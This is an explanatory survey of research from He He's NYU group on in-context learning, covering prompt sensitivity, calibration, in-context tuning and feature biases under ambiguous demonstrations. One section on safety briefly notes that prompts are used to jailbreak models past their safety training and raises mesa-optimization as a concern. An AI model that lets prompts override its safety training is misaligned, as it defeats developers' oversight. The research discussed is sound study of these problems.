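# He He's research on in-context learning: inductive biases, data origins and meta-learning

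## What in-context learning is and what He He's group asked about it

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A language model takes a text prompt and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine those probabilities. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, named the ability and showed how well GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, could do it. He He, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), has since led research on where the ability comes from and how reliable it is.

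### A worked prompt

Here is a small prompt for sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a text is favourable:

```
Is the review positive or negative?
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The first line is the instruction. The next two are demonstrations, each an input with its label. The label words, "Negative" and "Positive", stand for the two classes. The last line holds the test input and stops where a label should come. The model processes all four lines as one text and computes probabilities for the next token. Whoever runs the test compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" and takes the more probable word as the answer. The instruction is optional. The last three lines come from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which used them without one.

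A compact definition appears in Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, one of the papers from He He's group. Write $I$ for the instruction, $S$ for the set of demonstrations, $\sigma$ for their order and $x$ for the test input. The answer is then

$$f(x, I, S, \sigma) = \arg\max_{y}\; p(y \mid x, I, S, \sigma),$$

where $y$ runs over the label words. The function $p$ is the model, and it stays the same throughout. A different $I$, $S$ or $\sigma$ makes a different classifier out of the same weights.

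Fine-tuning, the standard method before GPT-3, changes the model's weights. Developers collect labelled examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and adjust the weights until the model predicts the labels well. This produces a separate version of the model for each task. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 only 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in its context window, the longest text it can take in at once (2,048 tokens). On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as fit. The last score was as good as that of the best fine-tuned models that, like GPT-3, could not look anything up.

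The model achieved most of that score without any demonstrations, so "learning" may be the wrong word. The model may learn a new task from the demonstrations, or they may only help it recognize a task that appeared many times in its training data. Brown and colleagues left this question open and meant their term to cover both possibilities.

### Why the ability was puzzling

GPT-3 got its abilities from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. If $a_1, \dots, a_L$ are the tokens in one stretch of that text, pre-training adjusts the weights $w$ to raise

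$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}; w),$$

added up over the whole collection. Nothing in this objective concerns tasks or demonstrations. Nor does the text supply many: news stories and web pages rarely consist of inputs paired with labels, one after another, all from the same task. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, take this mismatch as their starting point. Researchers had already shown that a model can acquire in-context learning if they train it on sequences of labelled examples, and that is not very surprising, since the model practises exactly what the test requires. GPT-3 had no such diet. Brown and colleagues did remark, in the caption to a diagram, that a single stretch of text sometimes contains repeated sub-tasks, but they did not test whether such repetition mattered.

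The other puzzle is that a handful of demonstrations fits many different rules. In the prompt above, the intended rule is that favourable reviews get "Positive", but the two demonstrations fit equally well with a rule that gives "Positive" to any text containing the word "film", or to any text whose first letter falls in the first half of the alphabet. If only twelve reviews were possible, labelling two of them would leave $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to label the other ten, all consistent with the demonstrations. Each further demonstration halves that number, so more than one labelling remains possible until every review has been labelled.

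So to give any answer on a new input, a learner must favour some rules over others that fit the examples equally well. Whatever makes it do so is called its inductive bias. Every learner has one, people included, and could not generalize without it. A human reader of the prompt above is guided partly by the wording, since "Sentiment", "Negative" and "Positive" make the rule nearly obvious. Replacing them with "Label", "0" and "1" removes much of that help.

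Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, give a cleaner example. If some favourable film reviews are labelled "1" and some unfavourable restaurant reviews "0", the labels could track either sentiment or subject. They argue that in-context learning can then succeed only if the model's inductive bias happens to suit the task, or if the person writing the prompt can supply a suitable one. A prompt at the time might hold 16 demonstrations. Context windows are now much longer, but a thousand reviews of each kind would be as ambiguous as eight. A demonstration on which the two rules disagree, such as an unfavourable film review, does help.

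### Faults known by 2021

In-context learning was also erratic. Zhao and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights the same four demonstrations from SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, in every possible order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, barely above chance, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the day. Accuracy also depended on which demonstrations were chosen and on the template around them, which could resemble a questionnaire, a conversation or a web page. Adding demonstrations did not always help. On DBPedia, a task of sorting texts into 14 topics, going from no demonstrations to one lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. Zhao and colleagues attributed such drops to the model's tendency to repeat the one label in the prompt.

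They put much of the instability down to label bias, a tendency to give some labels a high probability whatever the test input. The model predicts a label more often when it appears more often in the prompt. It is also biased towards labels near the end of the prompt, and this recency bias can outweigh the effect of the majority label. After three positive demonstrations and then a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of test sentences negative, although half of them were positive. The model also predicts label words more often if they are common in ordinary text. The 14 topics in DBPedia are equally frequent, yet GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

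Faults like these can make a model look less capable than it is. For one SST-2 prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 consistently gave "Positive" too much probability. Raising the probability required for a positive verdict from the usual 50% to 68% brought accuracy to 94%, because the model's probabilities already separated most of the positive reviews from the negative ones.

Calibration moves the cut-off without extra labelled data. Researchers put an empty input such as "N/A" in the test slot and record the probability the model gives each label. An unbiased model would split its probability evenly between the labels, but with the demonstrations above, the model gives "Positive" 61.8%. Researchers then divide each label's probability on a real input by its probability on the empty one, and pick the label with the larger result. With that prompt, a review that got 60% "Positive"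 would count as negative, because 60% is less than the model gives "Positive" on the empty input.

The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but order still mattered. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four demonstrations and found that calibration greatly improved average results but left them widely spread. They also looked for a pattern in the good orders and found none. An order that gave 88.7% with the largest model of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, gave 51.6% with the next size down. Between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3, the rankings of the 24 orders were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05). Size helped on some tasks. The largest GPT-3's accuracy barely changed with order on SST-2, but it still varied considerably when the task was to tell subjective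 sentences from objective ones.

These are old models, and newer ones are much steadier. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, along with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, on ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. Reordering the same demonstrations moved accuracy by a standard deviation of about 2.0 percentage points on average, and swapping in different demonstrations moved it by about 2.3. On AG News, a news-topic dataset that both groups used, the average for reordering was 2.7 points, compared with the 7 to 12 that Lu and colleagues reported for the GPT-2 models. The comparison is rough, since the two groups used different numbers of demonstrations and computed the spread slightly differently, but the drop is large. Order still matters about as much as the choice of demonstrations. Li and colleagues did not test the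 largest commercial models.

### He He and the four papers

He He is an associate professor of computer science and data science at NYU. NYU's *He He* profile also lists a doctorate from the University of Maryland, a postdoctoral position at Stanford and a year at Amazon Web Services working on dialogue systems. An older *He He* biography on Underline, a site for conference talks, mentions an affiliation with NYU's Alignment Research Group. He He is the last author of all four papers discussed below, a position that in this field usually goes to the senior researcher. Yanda Chen of Columbia University is the first author of three of them.

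Chen did the work for the earliest paper during a summer internship at AWS, with Ruiqi Zhong of Berkeley and two AWS researchers, Sheng Zha and George Karypis. In *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021) started from the faults above. They noted that pre-training does not optimize a model for learning from demonstrations, so erratic results are unsurprising. They asked whether training a model directly for this, on many tasks whose inputs contain demonstrations, would make it more accurate and less sensitive to order and wording. They call this training in-context tuning. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, published the paper in 2022.

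Chen and He He wrote the next paper with Chen Zhao, then at NYU, and Zhou Yu and Kathleen McKeown of Columbia. They were concerned that label bias can hide sensitivity, since a model that answers "Positive" to everything looks perfectly stable. They therefore asked how often answers change with the prompt after correcting for label bias, and whether an answer that changes easily is also more likely to be wrong. The paper appeared in a conference volume in 2023, according to He He's *Publications* page.

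The third paper, also from 2023, is about the problem of the film and restaurant reviews. Chenglei Si of Maryland and Dan Friedman of Princeton share first authorship, and their co-authors include Nitish Joshi of NYU, Shi Feng of the University of Chicago and Danqi Chen of Princeton. Si and colleagues asked which feature the model follows (its feature bias) when two features of the input predict the labels equally well, and whether changes to the prompt can make it follow the other.

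In 2024, after their sensitivity paper, Chen and colleagues asked what in the pre-training text produces in-context learning, even though ordinary text differs from prompts. Their candidate was parallel structures, pairs of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template.

### Why it bears on safety

He He is also one of roughly forty co-authors on *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda on AI safety. It describes 18 open problems, the first of which is that in-context learning is a black box. He He had an advisory role, so the argument is best credited to the group as a whole.

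They are concerned with what a model does after release. A prompt can change a model's behaviour without further training, and developers who do not understand how this works will struggle to predict the changes. People use in-context learning both to steer models towards wanted behaviour and to jailbreak them by getting past their safety training. Longer context windows make in-context learning more effective for both purposes.

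Anwar and colleagues describe two competing explanations of in-context learning. The first is that the model uses pattern-matching tricks closely tied to its training text. The second, which they call mesa-optimization, is that training has produced a model that itself runs a learning algorithm on the contents of the prompt. Experiments on simple statistical problems show that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can run such an algorithm, but it was unclear whether models trained on ordinary text do so. The answer would affect how much a developer can be reassured by knowing the training data, since a model that runs its own learning algorithm might learn things from a prompt that the developer would not expect from the data.

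A related question is whether a model can be prompted into any behaviour. If so, preventing jailbreaks entirely may be impossible. Anwar and colleagues cite a proof that a fairly small transformer can approximate any continuous function through its prompt alone, but the proof requires hand-set weights and unrealistically long prompts, so little can be concluded from it about models in use.

He He's four papers mostly concern simple tasks with short answers, which are very different from jailbreaks, but the underlying mechanism overlaps. Anwar and colleagues asked which properties of large text collections are responsible for in-context learning, and noted that most of the evidence came from simplified settings. The parallel-structures paper, posted two months earlier, used real web text. Anwar and colleagues also called for work on the inductive biases of any learning algorithm that a model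 runs on its prompt, and on how later training affects in-context learning. They hoped this work would let developers adjust the strength of in-context learning. One existing method they pointed to is instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks that each come with a written instruction. It makes the prompt less likely to override what a model learned before.

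## Training a model to learn from examples in its prompt

Chen and colleagues treated in-context tuning as a case of meta-learning, which means training a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) describe meta-learning as using entire tasks as training examples. Researchers then test the model on tasks left out of training, giving it only a few labelled examples of each.

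### The objective and one training step

Suppose a training task $T$ has an instruction $I_T$ and a large set of labelled examples $D_T$. From $D_T$ the researchers draw a few demonstrations, $S_T$. In-context tuning looks for weights $w$ that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \sum_{T}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_T} -\log p(y \mid x, S_T, I_T; w).$$

This is the same log-probability as in pre-training, except that it is computed only on the label of the last input, and the text before that label always has the form of a prompt.

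One training task might be to judge whether a comment is positive. The training program picks a wording of the instruction, such as "Is the comment positive?", and draws two demonstrations, "Good movie!" with "yes" and "Bad movie!" with "no". It adds a third comment without its label and runs the model on the whole text. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6, the loss is $-\log 0.6 \approx 0.51$. At 0.9, it would be about 0.11. Gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly to lower the loss. Later steps use other tasks, wordings and demonstrations. A rule that suits one task will often fail on the next, so the model does best if it infers the task from the prompt. After training, the weights stay fixed, and new tasks are specified only in the prompt.

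MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), the method of Finn and colleagues, adapts to a new task by changing the weights. It has two nested loops. The inner loop starts from shared weights $w$ and takes one or a few gradient steps on the task's few examples:

$$w_T = w - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(w; S_T),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer loop measures how well the adapted weights $w_T$ do on fresh examples $Q_T$ from the same task, and changes the starting point $w$ to reduce $\sum_T \mathcal{L}(w_T; Q_T)$. MAML is therefore a search for weights from which a small step on a new task brings a large improvement.

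The nesting makes this expensive. Since $w_T$ itself contains a gradient, the chain rule gives, for one inner step,

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w_T; Q_T) = \left(\mathbb{1} - \alpha \nabla^2 \mathcal{L}(w; S_T)\right) \nabla \mathcal{L}(w_T; Q_T),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2$ stands for second derivatives. A cheaper first-order version drops the second-derivative term, and this is the version that Chen and colleagues used for comparison. In-context tuning has no inner loop, because the model adapts while it processes the prompt. Nor does anyone have to choose a step size for the new task, which is hard to do well with five labelled examples.

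### What the training achieved

The experiments used two collections of tasks. One of them, LAMA, tests factual knowledge by giving the model a subject and asking for the object that has a given relation to it, such as a country's capital. Each of the 29 relations counts as a task, and the model chooses among about 21,000 words. Raw models raised their scores by copying answers from the demonstrations, so the researchers removed examples until no answer made up more than 2.5% of a task. They used BERT-type models for LAMA and rotated the relations so that each served as a test task once.

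BinaryClfs has 204 tasks with yes/no answers, including sentiment, topic and stance classification. The researchers used 73 tasks for testing and made sure no training task resembled a test task. They used two sizes of GPT-2. All models in the study had fewer than a billion weights, and each prompt had at most five demonstrations.

The table gives the results with five examples, except for instruction tuning, which uses none. LAMA scores are the percentage of first guesses that were right. BinaryClfs scores are AUC-ROC, the chance (in percent) that the model ranks a random "yes" item above a random "no" item, so random guessing would score 50.

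| Method | LAMA: BERT-Base | LAMA: BERT-Large | LAMA: DeBERTa-XLarge | BinaryClfs: GPT-2 Medium | BinaryClfs: GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model, examples in prompt | 14.1 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| Instruction tuning, no examples | 14.6 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 62.9 | 66.3 |
| MAML | 16.9 | 21.4 | not tested | 63.3 | 63.9 |
| Instruction tuning, then fine-tuning on the examples | 20.0 | 23.9 | 27.0 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
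| In-context tuning | 19.6 | 24.3 | 28.8 | 67.4 | 69.8 |

In-context tuning beat raw models by 7.6 points on LAMA, averaged over prompts with one, two and five demonstrations, and by 10.6 points on BinaryClfs. The LAMA advantage shrinks from about 10 points with one demonstration to about 5 with five. On BinaryClfs, much of the gain depends little on demonstrations. Instruction tuning alone raised GPT-2 Large from 58.3 to 66.3, and in-context tuning raised it to 69.8.

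The advantage over MAML was 2.8 points on LAMA and 5.1 on BinaryClfs. I would not put much weight on the second figure, because MAML did badly on BinaryClfs. On GPT-2 Large, it scored 63.9 after adapting to five examples, which was lower than the instruction-tuned model's score with no examples.

Fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model on the same examples is a stronger baseline, and the two methods perform almost equally well. Fine-tuning scores higher on BERT-Base at every number of demonstrations. In-context tuning leads by 0.4 points on both GPT-2 models and by a larger 1.3 to 1.9 points on DeBERTa-XLarge.

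Chen and colleagues argue that in-context tuning makes better use of a bias towards pattern matching that models acquire in pre-training, and that this bias is stronger in bigger models. The results are consistent with this explanation, but no experiment isolates the effect of the bias, because in-context tuning and MAML differ in their whole training procedure, and DeBERTa differs from BERT in design as well as size.

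### A parallel study with more examples

In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) developed almost the same method at the same time and tested it on a larger scale. They used 142 datasets, GPT-2 Large and 16 demonstrations, and split the datasets into training and test tasks in seven ways. They wrote no instructions or templates. Their best variant, the "channel" version, puts each label before its input and picks the label that makes the test input most probable.

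In this study, a model that first trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on the 16 examples had the higher average in six of the seven divisions, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that having 16 examples instead of five may favour gradient-based methods. That is plausible, but in their LAMA results, fine-tuning did not improve relative to in-context tuning as the number of examples rose from one to five.

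Fine-tuning and the channel version also differ in reliability, which averages don't show. Min and colleagues repeated each test with five sets of 16 examples and reported the worst result as well as the average. When the test tasks were natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), fine-tuning averaged 57.0 but fell to 44.6 with the worst sets. The channel version averaged 54.6 and fell to only 51.9. The channel version had the better worst-case result in four of the seven divisions.

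The standard version scored 45.6 when trained on 13 varied tasks, but only 38.8 when trained on 13 tasks limited to sentiment, topic and hate speech. Adding several instructions per task raised the channel version's score from 42.2 to 46.9 on the tasks that had them. Adding more demonstrations stopped helping at around 16, probably because GPT-2's context window of 1,024 tokens had little room for more.

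### Splitting up the variance

The other aim of in-context tuning was to make results depend less on accidents of the prompt. Accuracy $\mu$ varies with the instruction's wording $I$, the choice of demonstrations $S$ and their order $\sigma$. Since the researchers drew these independently, the total variance splits into

$$\mathrm{Var}[\mu] = \mathrm{Var}_I\big[\mathbb{E}_{S,\sigma}[\mu \mid I]\big] + \mathbb{E}_I\big[\mathrm{Var}_S[\mathbb{E}_\sigma[\mu \mid I,S]]\big] + \mathbb{E}_{I,S}\big[\mathrm{Var}_\sigma[\mu \mid I,S]\big].$$

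The terms measure the effects of wording, choice of demonstrations and order, respectively. Suppose that, with one wording, a model scores 60% with a set of demonstrations in one order and 80% in the other, and 50% with another set in either order. The variance from order is 100 for the first set and 0 for the second, which averages 50. The mean scores for the two sets are 70% and 50%, so the variance from choice is 100. The total, 150, is the variance of the four scores.

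In-context tuning cut the variance from the order of examples by 68% on LAMA and 83% on BinaryClfs, and the variance from the choice of examples by 56% and 40%. On GPT-2 Large, the variance from order fell from 8.84 to 1.58 and the variance from choice fell from 20.33 to 11.62. The standard deviation fell from 3.0 to 1.3 points for order, but only from 4.5 to 3.4 for choice. The variance from wording fell least, by 19% on LAMA, and it rose in one of six settings.

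Chen and colleagues attribute the steadier results to training, in which the model saw many orders and selections of demonstrations. But some of the stability may come from the tuned models relying less on their demonstrations, since a model that ignored them would be unaffected by their order. The tuned models did use them, but less than the raw ones on BinaryClfs, where five demonstrations added 7.3 points to the raw GPT-2 Large and 3.5 to the tuned one.

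### Unstable answers are more often wrong

In their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues left the models as they were and asked whether sensitivity could be informative. They defined the sensitivity of a single answer as the share of altered prompts that change it. With $f$ for the model's answer, as before, and $P$ for a set of altered prompts,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(I',S',\sigma')\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x,I,S,\sigma)\neq f(x,I',S',\sigma')\big].$$

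If three of ten altered prompts change the answer, the sensitivity is 0.3. The researchers altered prompts by substituting instructions written by other people, editing the instruction automatically, and reordering the demonstrations. They tested two open models, GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, on ten classification datasets.

Label bias had hidden much of the models' sensitivity. After a calibration step removed this bias, measured sensitivity was 99% higher on average, and up to 2.8 times the raw figure. With calibration, switching to an instruction written by another person changed 43% of GPT-J's answers and 50% of GPT-Neo's. Not all of these changes are the models' fault, because instructions for the same dataset can differ in meaning. For example, whether a review is positive is a slightly different question from whether its writer would recommend the product.

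Sensitive answers were also more likely to be wrong. The average correlation between sensitivity and accuracy ranged from −0.28 to −0.40, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. It varied widely between datasets. For GPT-J, it was −0.82 on DBPedia with reordered demonstrations and near zero (0.04) on WikiQA, a question-answering dataset, with rewritten instructions.

The paper builds on this with SenSel, a method that withholds an answer when its sensitivity exceeds a threshold. The usual alternative withholds an answer when the probability of the top label is too low. The researchers plotted the F1 score of the remaining answers against the share of questions answered, and compared the two methods by the area under the curve. With human-written instructions, SenSel led by 4.1 points on GPT-J and 5.0 on GPT-Neo. With reordering alone, which needs no instruction, it led by 3.0 and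 1.4 points. SenSel requires several runs of the model for every question.

The evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges. The difficulty of an input may cause both the instability and the error. SenSel can still use instability as a warning sign, but making answers more stable will not necessarily make them more accurate.

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, found a much stronger correlation, −0.88, with models that included GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2. The two figures measure different things, because Lu and colleagues compared averages for each combination of model and prompt, which smooths out the noise in single answers, and altered the test input while keeping the prompt around it fixed. The correlation weakened to −0.55 when the models always gave their most probable answer instead of sampling.

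### Sensitivity in newer models

Recent work disagrees about how much of the problem remains, partly because the measurements differ. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 templates on six benchmarks. They attribute much of the reported sensitivity to scoring methods that compare the probabilities of fixed answers or reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. He He's group scored answers by the probabilities of label words, so its figures may overstate how often a free-text answer would have changed.

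Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved an unchanged block of five demonstrations to different places in the prompt. In the worst case, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model changed 45.5% of its answers on AG News. Larger models generally changed fewer answers. On MNLI, an inference dataset, one move changed more than 20% of the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and fewer than 10% of those of the 70-billion version.

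*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that, among 50 open models, the larger ones were less sensitive. Supervised fine-tuning and adding demonstrations to the prompt also reduced sensitivity. But *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) finds that current models can still respond very differently to prompts with the same meaning, and that the template usually affects the model's scores more than the question does. Instruction-tuned models also still do worse when a valid instruction uses wording that was not in their training data, according to the review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

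### What became of in-context tuning

Longer context windows allowed researchers to train on far more demonstrations. Wenchong He, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Fine-tune Once*, used between about 20 and 1,500 per prompt, on models of around 7 billion weights. They also changed the objective. The original method computes a loss only on the final label, which wastes most of a long prompt. Their version counts every label in the sequence:

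$$-\sum_{k=0}^{n}\log p(y_k \mid x_0,y_0,\dots,x_{k-1},y_{k-1},x_k; w).$$

The term for $k=0$ trains the model to answer without demonstrations, the term for $k=5$ trains it to answer with five, and so on, all in one pass. On datasets not used in training, this method beat training with few demonstrations by 1.3 to 4.2 points across five kinds of task. It performed almost as well as fine-tuning a separate model for each task, which narrowed the gap MetaICL had left.

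In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to tables of data. They generated about three million artificial prediction tasks, with up to 1,024 demonstrations each, and trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on them. Its accuracy on real tables kept rising as the number of demonstrations grew from 8 to 1,024, and it roughly matched random forests, a standard method for such data. It beat general models such as GPT-5-mini by about 15% on average when prompts held many examples. The order of the demonstrations still mattered, so the researchers combined the model's answers over several orders.

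Zhang, Lv and colleagues reported in *More is not always better?* (2025) that performance tends to level off and then decline as the number of demonstrations grows. They attribute this to noise in the added data and to the plain log-probability objective, which in-context tuning also uses, and propose a reweighted version of that objective.

The choice of training demonstrations can also undermine the skill. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, trained four open models on translation, database queries and similar tasks. When they picked demonstrations at random, as both 2021 papers did, the models gradually stopped using them, and even a closely related example in the prompt barely helped. When they always picked similar examples, the models did worse on inputs without a close match and became more prone to copying. Mixing random and similar demonstrations avoided both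 problems. Each model was trained on a single task, which it could store in its weights instead of learning from the prompt. Training on many tasks and testing on new ones makes this harder, so the result raises a concern about the 2021 method but does not refute it.

How well the acquired skill transfers to other tasks is less certain. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion weights on exercises that define a term and then ask a question answerable only from the definition. The model became much better at classification with made-up label words, gaining 17.6 points on TREC, a question-type dataset, and 17.2 on DBPedia. But it did not improve on a test that required combining two made-up word endings according to definitions in the prompt. Several models trained on that test's own format scored almost perfectly on it, but they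 did not generally improve on other tests of combining rules. The models got better at the particular use of the prompt they were trained on, which fits MetaICL's finding that varied training tasks matter.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) describes training models on a broad collection of tasks, then testing how well they adapt to the prompt on unrelated tasks. Instruction-tuned models adapted poorly, while raw models were a very strong baseline. In 15 comparisons of multiple-choice accuracy, the newly trained models matched the raw models in 10, beat them in three and lost in two. In 2021, raw models with under a billion parameters had gained 7.6 and 10.6 points from this kind of training. Today's stronger raw models have less to gain, and much of the training's value now lies in preserving an ability that instruction tuning tends to weaken.

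## Which features models prefer when the examples are ambiguous

Practice with demonstrations does not settle what a model should do when two different rules fit them. Si and colleagues wrote prompts of this kind and recorded which rule the model's answers followed. A short prompt in their format might be:

```
Input: A moving film, beautifully acted. Label: 1
Input: The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. Label: 0
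Input: Delicious food and friendly staff. Label:
```

These demonstrations are underspecified because sentiment and subject predict their labels equally well. The last line is a favourable restaurant review, so a model that follows sentiment will answer "1", and one that follows subject will answer "0".

### Measuring a feature bias

A feature here is a function $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each text. With $f(x)$ for the model's answer and $D$ for the test items, the feature accuracy is

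$$\text{accuracy on } h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)=h(x)\big].$$

The two features disagree on every item in $D$ and there are only two labels, so each answer matches exactly one feature and the two accuracies add up to 1. If a model follows sentiment on 900 of 1,200 items, its accuracy is 0.75 on sentiment and 0.25 on subject.

A score of 0.5 means the answers favour neither feature, but it doesn't show that the model uses both. Each feature assigns "1" to half of the test items, so a model that guesses at random, or always answers "1", also scores 0.5. Si and colleagues calibrated the label probabilities and shuffled the demonstrations, which makes constant answers less likely.

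Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight per label. The researchers averaged results over three random samples of demonstrations and used 1,200 test items. In January 2023, they tested two OpenAI models: davinci, the raw GPT-3, and text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model. The four tasks were the sentiment of film and restaurant reviews, the toxicity of online comments, entailment between two sentences, and yes/no questions about a passage. In each task, the researchers compared the standard feature, which the dataset was built to test, with one alternative at a time. The alternatives included a text's source, length, and final punctuation mark, and lexical overlap (whether every word of one text also appears in the other).

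The table gives accuracy on the standard feature in percent, averaged over its rivals.

| Standard feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.3 | 97.3 |
| Entailment | 31.9 | 66.1 |
| Answer to the question | 38.2 | 73.4 |
| Toxicity | 45.8 | 45.9 |

Both models strongly favoured sentiment. On the two tasks with paired texts, davinci leaned towards the rival features and text-davinci-002 towards the standard one. Si and colleagues say davinci generally preferred shallow lexical features on these tasks, but its results for entailment were more mixed. Its strongest preference there was for genre (whether the text came from government documents or from fiction or telephone calls), which it followed on 88.5% of items. It followed lexical overlap on 69.5% and length on a nearly even 52.3%, but preferred entailment to the presence of negation words.

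The toxicity average also hides differences between features. Davinci showed little preference between toxicity and the gender, race or religion mentioned in a comment, but it followed capital letters over toxicity on 67.6% of items and length over toxicity on 63.4%. In the film reviews, it followed length over sentiment on only 1.6% of items. A model's bias toward a feature therefore depends on the alternative, and the film reviews don't show that davinci ignores length in general.

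### How text-davinci-002 was trained

Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks, and they describe the model as trained with human feedback. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Many readers would take Si and colleagues to mean this method, but a footnote in the OpenAI piece says the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different" one.

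*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post, corrects the widespread belief that OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's list of its models, which *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces, the company used supervised fine-tuning on answers that people wrote and on model outputs that they rated 7 out of 7, so human judgement did select the training data. According to a comment under the post, OpenAI's Jan Leike said that a mix of previously trained models had produced the rated outputs, so reinforcement learning may have had an indirect influence.

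The two models also differ in their pre-training. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) lists code-davinci-002 as the base of text-davinci-002, and code-davinci-002 was trained on billions of lines of code as well as ordinary text. The comparison with davinci therefore can't show whether the tuning or the different base caused the shift towards standard features.

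### Four ways to steer the model

A user might want either feature, so Si and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, one at a time:

- Meaningful label words replace "1" and "0", for example "movie" and "other" if the source is the intended feature. Many come with a short question, as in "Length?" before "short" or "long".
- An instruction at the top of the prompt describes the intended feature.
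- An explanation follows each demonstration's input, such as "The review ends with a period ('.'). Therefore, the answer is 0." The model then writes one for the test item before it answers.
- Disambiguating examples take the place of eight of the 16 demonstrations. The two features disagree on them, and the label follows the intended one.

The next table gives the average change in accuracy on the intended feature, in percentage points. The columns for the standard feature leave out sentiment, where accuracy had little room to rise.

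| Change to the prompt | To standard: davinci | To standard: text-davinci-002 | To rival: davinci | To rival: text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy (%) | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanation | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

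Instructions barely helped the raw model, which is unsurprising because it hadn't been trained to follow them. Every method helped text-davinci-002 on average, but even explanations, which helped most, raised accuracy on the rival features to only about 64%.

The averages also hide large differences between features. When text-davinci-002 classified reviews, disambiguating examples raised its accuracy on the review's source from 7.6% to 99.3%, but its accuracy on final punctuation only from 0.9% to 2.0%.

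The punctuation result is odd because punctuation predicted all 16 labels in those prompts, while sentiment predicted only eight, no better than chance. Suppose a learner considers only these two rules and expects one label in ten to be wrong. Each demonstration that fits punctuation and contradicts sentiment multiplies the odds on punctuation by $0.9/0.1 = 9$, so eight of them multiply the odds by $9^8$, or about 43 million. A learner that still follows sentiment on 98% of items must have started with an extreme preference for it or never considered the punctuation rule.

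### Recognizing a task or learning one

Brown and colleagues had left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or only recognizes one it already knows. Researchers call these two possibilities task learning and task recognition. Si and colleagues take the cases where wording beat extra evidence as a sign that recognition plays a part, and they connect this to two earlier papers. Sewon Min and others had found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) that models can largely ignore whether the labels in the demonstrations are right. Sang Michael Xie and others had proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference, in which the model infers a hidden task $T$ behind the prompt. In simplified form,

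$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{T} p(y \mid T, \text{prompt})\; p(T \mid \text{prompt}).$$

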